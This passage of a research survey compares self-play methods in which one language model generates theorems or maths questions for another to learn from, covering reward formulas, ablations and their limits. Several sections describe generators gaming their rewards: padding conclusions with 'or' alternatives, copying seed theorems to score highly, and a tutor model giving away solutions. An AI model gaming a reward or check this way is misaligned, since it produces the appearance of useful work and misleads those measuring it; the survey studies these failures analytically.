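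In early experiments, the generator mostly wrote algebraic manipulations, even when its prompt contained number theory. Dong and Ma explain that if each theorem's reward is calculated separately, the generator's best strategy may be to write only one kind. They therefore give more weight to generated theorems that resemble targets the learner has not yet proved. *LeanConjecturer* still lists both this loss of variety and unstable training as problems with STP.

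 According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the instability comes from training data that keeps changing during self-play.

Some weak theorems still passed. One published example states that (xⁿ − 1) mod (x − 1) is at most 1 for whole numbers x and n, with n above 1. Since x − 1 divides xⁿ − 1, the remainder is always 0, so the theorem is true but weaker than it could be. *STP* describes the theorem as somewhat unusual but suggests that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

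The generated theorems did help overall. With 128 attempts per problem, the final model solved 61.2 per cent of miniF2F, a test of high-school maths in Lean, compared with 50.4 per cent for its starting model. Leaving the generated theorems out of the final round of training lowered the score to 58.3 per cent. In a run with another proof checker, Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved targets succeeded, so the targets alone gave the learner almost nothing to learn from.

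In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat needless complexity as a known problem in STP and in an earlier system, Minimo, whose conjectures became longer rather than deeper. They model theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given type would prove them at nearly the same rate. If the network is sufficiently connected, a generator that moves at random along the links lets the learner prove exponentially more theorems over time. But these could all be variations on one idea, such as ever longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose choosing theorems that bring more of the network within a few steps of what the learner can prove. This remedy is theoretical and depends on a good measure of similarity between theorems.

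### Self-Guided Self-Play

Dong and Ma also worked with Bailey and colleagues on Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which adds a model that scores each generated theorem. The aim is to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. *CompassPlay* later used the same set, but presented its generator with targets that the learner had already proved.

The targets come from a large collection of maths problems that software had translated into Lean. Such translations can be false. When Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved targets from a similar collection by hand, 13 were unprovable, for example because an assumption was missing. Bailey and colleagues first removed problems that existing provers solved easily, which tends to raise the share of faulty problems, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. But Lean theorems, unlike exam questions, can be tested by having a prover attempt their negations.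 The researchers did this for every theorem and removed those the prover showed to be false. GPT-5 mini then looked for other unprovable theorems in a sample of 5,000, which left the 3,323 targets. Some unprovable targets may remain, so a perfect score may be impossible.

The generator, the learner and the scoring model all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In each round, the generator writes one theorem for each target that the learner has not yet proved. It is given the target and prompted to write a simpler theorem that would help to prove it. The learner makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, then trains on its correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half.

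The generator's reward is

r = d × g

The difficulty part, d, is 0 if the learner never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. Otherwise d = 1 − s. This resembles Absolute Zero's reward but adds a rule against easy problems.

The other part, g, comes from the scoring model, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide. It rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also marks whether any premises are redundant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If complexity is 3 or 4, g is 0. Otherwise,

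g = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

so the highest possible score is 8. The trainer then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1, which does not change their order.

The table applies the formula to some invented theorems, of which only the very easy lemma is in the easiest 30 per cent.

| Theorem | s | d | g | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lemma that is directly useful for the target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
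| Clear theorem on an unrelated subject | 0.125 | 0.875 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Many unrelated statements joined by "or" | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| False but relevant theorem | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Very easy, relevant lemma | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Without the score, the "or" theorem would earn 0.875 and the useful lemma 0.5. The score reduces the "or" theorem's reward to 0. But the unrelated theorem earns as much as the useful lemma, because low relevance only reduces g, while high complexity sets it to 0. This weakness may matter little in practice, since a generator that has just read the target is probably less likely to write something unrelated.

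### What the generator wrote without the score

To test the scoring model, Bailey and colleagues ran the same method without its score, leaving d as the whole reward. After about four million generations, the generator began to produce many more theorems that the learner could use for training. The share with "or" in the conclusion also rose above 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as a target's. With the score, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

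In one example, both versions of the generator received the same target about the sides of a triangle. By round 195, the version with the score wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths. This is a useful step because one can prove the target by proving each possible order separately. The version without the score wrote a convoluted statement with several alternatives.

Alternatives joined by "or" in a theorem's conclusion can make it harder to prove without adding any mathematics worth learning. Some theorems do need them. If x² = 4, then x = 2 or x = −2, and dropping either alternative would make the conclusion wrong.

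Bailey and colleagues do not analyse how the learner proved these theorems, but the logic of "or" suggests an explanation. Proving A is enough to prove "A or B", so adding B can never make a provable theorem false. Strengthening a theorem's conclusion to make it harder is riskier, because the result may be false and earn no reward.

Suppose a conclusion joins four statements with "or", and one is easy to prove while the others are false. If the learner picks one at random and tries to prove it, s is 0.25 and the generator's reward is 0.75. The easy statement alone would have s = 1 and a reward of 0. Once the learner gets better at spotting the right statement, the generator can add four more false ones. A random choice would then succeed one time in eight, for a reward of 0.875. Real provers don't choose at random, and Lean can try several alternatives automatically, but this kind of pressure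 would explain why the conclusions kept growing.

The same trick can make a theorem look relevant. If the generator adds "or x² ≥ 0" to an unproved target, the learner can prove the result without proving the target. Other "or" theorems need an argument that covers every case, but many of the cases may be routine. Either way, the learner practises working through long statements, which would not help much with targets that are mostly short. This is also an inference, though it fits the finding that more usable theorems did not lead to more solved targets.

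### How much each part helped

Bailey and colleagues count a target as solved if the learner has proved it at least once during training. To compare runs, they fit this curve to the share solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the number of generations so far, R₀ is the initial share, M is the midpoint of the curve, B controls how quickly the curve rises, and A is the share it would eventually approach.

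| Version | Sees a target | Generator trained | Scoring model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | A = 67.1% |
| No score | Yes | Yes | No | A = 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, but better than RLVR on the targets alone |
| No target | No | Yes | No | No better than RLVR on the targets alone |

The score adds 1.6 percentage points to the fitted final value. Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve 100 times, each time to a random half of its data, and the final value had a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent. If both values in the comparison are that uncertain, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gain itself. The refits also can't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first. The full method was ahead throughout training, which is some further evidence for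 it, but an early lead in a cumulative count can last a long time.

The scoring model had a very large effect on what the generator wrote but a small, uncertain effect on how many targets the learner solved. One reason may be that the generator without the score collapsed only after about four million generations, when its earlier theorems had already helped the learner. Longer runs might show a larger difference.

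Showing the generator a target seems to matter more than the score. The run without targets also had no score, so it is fairer to compare it with the run that had targets but no score than with the full method. This comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from the targets, and the run with targets but no score also clearly beat RLVR on the targets alone. Without targets, the generator still wrote many theorems that the learner found difficult, but they did not help it solve more targets.

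The frozen generator kept writing the same kinds of theorem, and the learner soon mastered them. The number of theorems the learner could train on fell during the run, until the method was close to ordinary RLVR. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed generator when it trains on variants of a particular problem. The trained generator did better than the frozen one, even though it ended up writing mostly "or" theorems. Formatting may account for part of the difference, because the starting model produced a theorem in the required format only 51.5 per cent of the time and training the generator improved this.

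### How far the comparison with other methods goes

The best RLVR run left 1,346 targets unsolved after four million generations. SGS solved almost 10 per cent of these, or roughly 130, in eight million. Bailey and colleagues chose these targets because that RLVR run failed on them, so it necessarily scores zero. A second or longer run might solve some of them too, so they may not all be beyond the reach of RLVR, although Bailey and colleagues present them that way. In the fitted curves, which are a better comparison, the final solve rate of SGS is 7 per cent above that of RLVR.

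After 6.3 million generations, SGS had also solved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts per target. The smaller SGS model had trained on these targets for many rounds, and its total included every target it had proved at any point, whereas the larger model had not trained on them. The result shows that long training can make up for size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the smaller model is the better prover in general.

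STP solved more targets than SGS at first, but SGS overtook it after about a million generations. The two methods also train the learner differently, so the scoring model may not be the reason.

Another result is some evidence that the generated theorems served as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the learner trained on more of a target's related theorems as it got closer to solving that target. But a learner improving for any reason would find both the target and its related theorems easier.

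### A rubric written after reading the output

Bailey and colleagues developed the scoring rubric from a long test run, not from a general theory of useful theorems. They read the generated theorems and changed the scoring prompt to penalize the flaws they found. The final rubric gives no reward for a conclusion that joins several unrelated statements with "or", so the low share of "or" theorems under SGS is partly a result of the rubric. It shows that the generator learned to satisfy the rubric, but the number of solved targets is better evidence that the theorems were useful.

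The generator's average score started high and stayed high, which could mean that its theorems remained useful or that it kept satisfying the rubric in some other way. For example, the rubric has no criterion for contradictory premises. If a theorem assumes both x > 1 and x < 0, the learner can prove any conclusion from them in Lean, even one that looks short and relevant. A generator could make such a contradiction moderately hard to find, though Bailey and colleagues do not report that this happened.

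The scoring model does not learn during self-play. Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it beforehand on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because only 54.7 per cent of its scores were in the correct format; afterwards, more than 99 per cent were. Since the model then stays fixed, its standards can't drift with the generator's output, as they could in Multi-Agent Evolve. But it also can't learn to recognise a new trick, or learn that a different kind of theorem has become more useful.

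Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed scoring model won't be enough for the hardest problems. They suggest training it on the learner's later results, for instance by giving a theorem a high label if the learner solves the target soon afterwards. *Survive or Collapse* notes that this kind of scoring model could be combined with the paper's gate on training data. In SGS, Lean already keeps the learner from training on incorrect proofs, so the score is used to discourage theorems that are valid but useless.

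### When the learner's answers lose variety

The generator can also stop improving because of a change in the learner. SGS gives no reward at s = 0 or s = 1, so the generator needs theorems that the learner proves on some attempts but not all. Whether a theorem meets this condition depends on its difficulty and on how much the learner's attempts differ from one another.

Suppose half the theorems can be proved only with one strategy, and the other half only with a second. A learner that chooses between the strategies at random has a solve rate of about 0.5 on every theorem, and the generator earns about 0.5 for each. If the learner starts using the first strategy every time, its solve rate becomes 1 on half the theorems and 0 on the rest. Its average solve rate is still 0.5, but the generator earns nothing.

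A partial change can also have this effect. If the learner has a 50 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, its eight attempts will all succeed or all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. If its chance is 99 per cent, all eight will succeed about 92 per cent of the time.

Bailey and colleagues observed this when they trained the learner with CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does. The learner's entropy fell quickly, its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the generator received too little reward to learn. The fitted final solve rate was essentially the same as with CISPO alone.

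Giving no reward at s = 0 keeps the generator from being rewarded for false theorems, but it also makes the generator depend on a learner whose answers vary between attempts.

In their main runs, Bailey and colleagues avoided the problem by training the learner only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time. Entropy still declined slowly when the learner trained on the targets alone, but remained stable when it also trained on generated theorems. They suggest that new theorems keep the learner's attempts varied, and that this variety gives the generator a reward to learn from. For methods like CISPO, they recommend either rewarding the learner for varied output or penalising it for moving too far from its starting model.

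## Paying the generator for the learner's improvement: SOAR and CompassPlay

Lean's compiler could confirm that a generated theorem had a correct proof, but Bailey and colleagues needed a separate model to judge whether the theorem was worth proving. A more direct approach is to train the learner on an input and measure what it gains:

r = performance after training on the input − performance before

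Researchers call this gain learning progress. It compares the learner before and after training, unlike PAIRED's regret, which compares the learner with another agent. If a question lacks a fact needed to answer it and the learner never matches the reference answer, training on it should change nothing, so the reward should be 0. The reward should also be 0 for a question that the learner always solves. A wrong answer key that teaches the learner a mistake should lower its performance, making the reward negative.

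The idea comes from research on artificial curiosity. One way to make an agent explore is to reward it for observations it predicts badly. But if such an agent finds a television showing random noise, it may watch forever, because it can never predict the next frame. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in the agent's predictions instead, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later used a similar reward in robots. Predictions of random noise never improve, so the agent gets no reward for watching the television. The stumping reward encourages unanswerable questions much as a reward for prediction error encourages watching noise.

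*Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) used learning progress to reward a teacher that chose sub-tasks for another agent. The reward was based on that agent's relative improvement. This kind of reward is harder to use for a language model that writes its own questions, because someone has to measure the improvement.

### Training copies of the learner

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measured the learner's improvement by brute force. Their method, SOAR, is for a learner that is stuck. They let Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempt maths problems 128 times each and kept only those it never solved, where ordinary RLVR has almost nothing to reinforce. They used half of these problems for training and half for the final test.

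The generator and the learner both start from the same Llama model. One round runs as follows.

1. The generator writes 256 questions with answers, which SOAR divides into four sets of 64. The prompt is the same every time and contains none of the hard problems.
2. For each set, four copies of the learner train on its questions for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems. The set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the learner before this training.
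4. All 64 questions in a set receive the set's reward, and the generator's update compares each set with the average of the other three.
5. SOAR discards the copies. But if the average gain over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, it keeps a copy trained on the best set as the new learner.

SOAR checks only the format of the questions and answers. Sundaram and colleagues expect the reward itself to discourage degenerate questions.

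Sharing one reward among 64 questions weakens that pressure. If the four sets produce gains of 3, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points, the best set is about 2.7 points above the average of the others, so the update makes all its questions more probable, including any that are impossible. A good question in a set with no gain becomes less probable. Many rounds should average out some of these mistakes, but each question has little effect on the result. If 64 questions contributed equally to a gain of two points, each would add about 0.03 points, while the smallest difference SOAR can measure, one more correct answer from one of the four copies, is about 0.4 points.

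The method also takes a lot of compute. Each round requires 16 training runs for the learner, and the generator trains for up to 200 rounds. One full run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours.

### Progress on problems that the learner never solved

To compare generators, Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh learner for each one, using 128 of its questions together with the hard problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each learner solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

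| Learner's training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems and questions from a solve-rate generator | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems and questions from SOAR's generator | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Hard problems and 128 existing MATH questions | 21.8 | 11.9 |

The untrained learner scores above zero because it attempted the problems again. The solve-rate generator used Absolute Zero's reward, which is 1 − s, or zero for an unsolved question, averaged over each set of 64. Extra computing alone did not close the gap. A learner trained only on the hard MATH problems, with four times as many attempts at each, reached 12.4 per cent.

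SOAR's lead over the solve-rate reward is less certain than it looks from the averages. Only three generators were trained with the solve-rate reward, and the questions from one of them did little or nothing to improve the learner's results on any benchmark. On MATH, the standard deviation across runs was 7.5 points for the solve-rate reward and 3.7 for SOAR. On OlympiadBench, which neither reward had used, the learner scored 11.1 per cent with questions from SOAR's generator if that generator had trained with HARP, but only 9.0 if it had trained with MATH. With questions from the solve-rate generators, the learner averaged 9.1.

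The questions differed more clearly in variety. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct concepts a collection contains. The score was 34.9 for 128 questions from the untrained model, 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's generators, and 10.8 for the solve-rate generators. One likely reason is that SOAR rewards what the whole set of questions teaches, whereas a set of near-copies can have an ideal average solve rate and still teach the learner only one thing.

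SOAR's noisy reward may also have changed the generator less. The untrained model's questions sometimes worked as well as SOAR's, and training mainly made good results more consistent. Sundaram and colleagues describe this as sharpening an ability the model already had. Training made the generator better at choosing exercises but did not make it better at solving the hard MATH problems.

### Well-posed questions and wrong answers

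Sundaram and colleagues then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet classify 375 or more questions from each generator. The table gives percentages.

| Judgement | Untrained | Solve-rate reward | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posed | 53.6 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| Correct reference answer | 23.2 | 55.5 | 36.5 |
| Ambiguous or missing information | 42.4 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Mathematically impossible | 4.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

SOAR's questions helped the learner most, although little more than a third had a correct answer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure and whether it is well-posed matter more for a stuck learner than whether its answer is correct.

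The result shows that a collection with many wrong answers can be useful. It is weaker evidence that questions need to be well-posed. Of the questions that had led SOAR to replace its learner, 64.6 per cent were well-posed, almost the same share as under the solve-rate reward. Yet learners trained on these questions scored 18.9 per cent on MATH, compared with 14.1 per cent for those trained on the solve-rate questions. Variety could explain that difference, since the share of well-posed questions could not. To measure the effect of the wrong answers, someone would need to correct them and train another learner on the same questions.

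A wrong answer from the generator may do little harm because the learner seldom matches it. If all the learner's attempts fail in the same way, the question produces no update. The solve-rate reward is zero for such a question, which probably explains why more of the answers were correct when the generator was trained with that reward. SOAR doesn't penalise the question separately.

The share of impossible questions rose from 4.7 to 8.2 per cent, although the reward was supposed to remove them. These are about 18 and 31 questions, so the rise could be due to chance. The share of ambiguous questions halved, which suggests that the reward discouraged some faults. But an impossible question can still receive a positive reward if it is in the same set as useful ones.

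### Estimating the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay* scores each task separately and does not train copies of the learner. It uses gradients, which a trainer computes anyway to update a model. A gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss, a measure of error.

*CompassPlay* computes one gradient, g, from a verified solution to the generated task. It computes another, g_ref, from solutions to reference tasks that represent what the learner should get better at. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small training step on the generated task should also reduce the loss on the reference tasks. For a step of size η,

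reduction in reference loss ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

The dot product g · g_ref multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. It can be high simply because g is long, so the reward divides by the lengths of both gradients:

r = (g · g_ref) / (|g| × |g_ref|)

This is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

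Suppose a model has two parameters and g_ref is (3, 4). A task whose gradient is also (3, 4) has a dot product of 25 and a cosine of 1. A task with the gradient (10, 0) has a higher dot product, 30, but a cosine of 0.6. In a comparison with one run each, the cosine reward beat the dot product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on maths.

A task can earn this reward only if the learner solves it on some attempts but not all. The code executor or proof checker therefore still has to exclude impossible tasks, and the cosine only ranks those that remain.

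### Coding, mathematics and cost

The coding experiment kept Absolute Zero's training loop and changed only the generator's reward. The reference set was 32 maths problems with worked solutions. The generator never saw this set, and the learner still practised only on programs. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three coding and five maths benchmarks over the last quarter of training.

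| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Learner only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Training only the learner did about as well on maths as also training the generator with the difficulty reward. So the difficulty reward apparently added nothing there, although the learner-only result comes from a single run. (The generator still changes in that run, because it shares the learner's weights.)

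Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and about 2.7 on maths. The maths result is less certain, because the standard deviation of the gradient-alignment score across three runs was 2.9 points, larger than the gain. Gradient alignment also used 32 reference solutions from the training half of MATH, which the difficulty reward did not use, and one of the five maths benchmarks is a sample of MATH problems. Training the learner directly on those 32 solutions would be a useful comparison.

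A run with gradient alignment took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At 60 GPU-hours the two scored about the same (57.2 and 57.4 per cent on coding, 47.1 and 46.9 on maths), and gradient alignment pulled ahead only later in training.

*CompassPlay* also compares its method with SOAR. SOAR had no public code, so the researchers wrote their own version, which differed from the original in five ways. They ran it once, for 20 rounds, which took 109 GPU-hours. The trained model scored 42.2 per cent on coding and 33.2 per cent on maths, both lower than before training. Sundaram's team trained for up to 200 rounds on a different kind of task, so this run is weak evidence of how well SOAR can work. It does show how much compute is needed to measure progress directly. Each round took 16 separate training runs and produced at most four different rewards for 256 tasks.

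### Copies of the reference theorem

In the Lean experiments, which used Bailey's set of 3,323 target theorems, the generator learned to copy. It received a seed theorem that the learner had already proved and had to write a new theorem. *CompassPlay* used the learner's proof of that seed as the reference.

A copy of the seed has nearly the same proof, so the cosine between its gradient and the reference gradient is close to 1. By iteration 75, copies made up 96 per cent of the theorems that qualified for the reward. At iteration 39, 77.5 per cent differed from the seed only in the names of theorems and variables. Under the difficulty reward, copies fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40.

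Sundaram and colleagues had a similar problem in early tests. Their generator often copied example questions from its prompt, so they removed the examples. Bailey's generator is also given a theorem, but the learner has not yet proved it, so an exact copy would probably have a solve rate of 0 and receive no reward.

The repair in *CompassPlay* multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

r = cosine × (1 − J)

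J is the number of distinct tokens that the new theorem and its seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. Suppose each statement has 20 distinct tokens. If the new theorem copies the seed but changes two tokens, the statements share 18 of 22, so J is 0.82 and a cosine of 1 yields only 0.18. If they share 10 of 30, J is 0.33 and a cosine of 0.4 yields 0.27.

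With this factor, the measured share of copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to 150. But J compares wording, and a generator can change the wording without changing the mathematics. In the example, a copy that renamed six tokens would share 14 out of 26, so J would be 0.54 and the copy would earn 0.46, more than the new theorem. An audit at iteration 40 that ignored names found that only 1.0 per cent of theorems were pure renamings, so the generator had not learned to do this by then. The later figures count shared tokens, however, so they could miss heavily renamed copies.

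The copies reduced the number of solved targets surprisingly little. The table shows how many more targets were solved under each reward than under the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

| Reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Extra targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The learner also trains on its proofs of the real targets, which may explain why it kept improving while the generator mostly copied. Each row comes from one run, and differences of this size are small relative to the 3,323 targets.

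By iteration 150, training with the combined reward had solved 2,031 targets, and training with the difficulty reward had solved 2,010. Training with the combined reward reached 2,010 after 93 iterations, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. New solutions come slowly late in training, so a lead of only 21 targets can correspond to a saving of many iterations.

### What a gain can leave unpunished

A useless action can survive under a learning-progress reward if it does not reduce the gain. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, found a clear case when they trained a language model as a maths tutor. The tutor talked to a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about a problem. The student then attempted a similar problem 16 times, seeing its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. If its solve rate improved, the reward was based on

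gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

An increase from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as a gain of 0.5 because it is half of the possible improvement. The student model's weights never changed, so any gain had to come from what it had written during the conversation.

With the tutor's words hidden, stating the answer no longer raised the reward directly. But without any further rule, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations and achieved the same gain. Macina and colleagues argue that training leaves a behaviour in place if it doesn't lower the reward. They added checks for factual errors and for giving away the solution, and replaced the reward with a penalty if either check failed. Impossible questions in SOAR's sets may persist for a similar reason, since each one wastes a little training time but otherwise hardly reduces the generator's reward.

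The tutor also stopped making the student work alone by withdrawing its help. Withdrawing help benefits the student after the conversation, when the reward no longer measures it. SOAR may likewise undervalue a question whose benefit takes more than ten training steps to appear.

A real improvement in the learner can also have little to do with the content of the questions. Shao and colleagues improved a Qwen model by training it with random rewards, and with such a learner, a generator might receive a large learning-progress reward even for meaningless questions. SOAR's results are less open to this objection because it used a Llama model.

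Both methods also depend on the reference tasks. If the reference set covers only algebra, the generator may get no reward for a good geometry question, and if the set contains wrong answers, the generator can be rewarded for teaching them. SOAR's choice of reference problems makes wrong answers more likely, for the same reason as in Humanity's Last Exam. SOAR kept the 719 of 5,000 MATH problems that the learner failed on every attempt. If 1 per cent of the 5,000 had wrong answers that the learner never matched, all 50 would be among the 719, making up 7 per cent of them. These problems would mostly add nothing to the measured gain but would make it less sensitive to real progress.

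### Learning without a reference set

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose measuring how much a model can learn from generated data without choosing reference tasks. They separate patterns that a model of limited size can learn from whatever still looks random to it. Their measure of the learnable part, called epiplexity, comes from earlier work by Finzi and others. It can be estimated roughly as

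learnable information ≈ sum over all tokens of (loss when first seen − loss after training)

A sequence of random decimal digits takes about 3.3 bits per digit to encode before training and, unless the model memorises it, the same number afterwards. The difference is 0, as it should be for the noisy television. A simple repeating pattern also gives a low total, because the model learns it almost at once, while data with richer patterns gives a higher one.

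Liu and colleagues estimated this quantity during self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. It fluctuated sharply between iterations rather than rising steadily. Tasks that required writing a program from examples contained much more learnable information than those that required predicting an input or output. The experiments were small and did not use the estimates to reward a generator.

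Learnable information also may not be useful, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend measuring task accuracy alongside it. If a generator always gave answers one too high, a learner could pick up the rule, and that rule would count as learnable structure under the measure. A reference set with correct answers would expose the error.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) builds a related score into the generator's training. It fits a small language model to the previous round's questions and answers, then uses that model to estimate how much new information each question adds. The small model learns the text of the round, not how to get from a question to its answer. A high score can therefore show that a question is new, but not that it has an answer.
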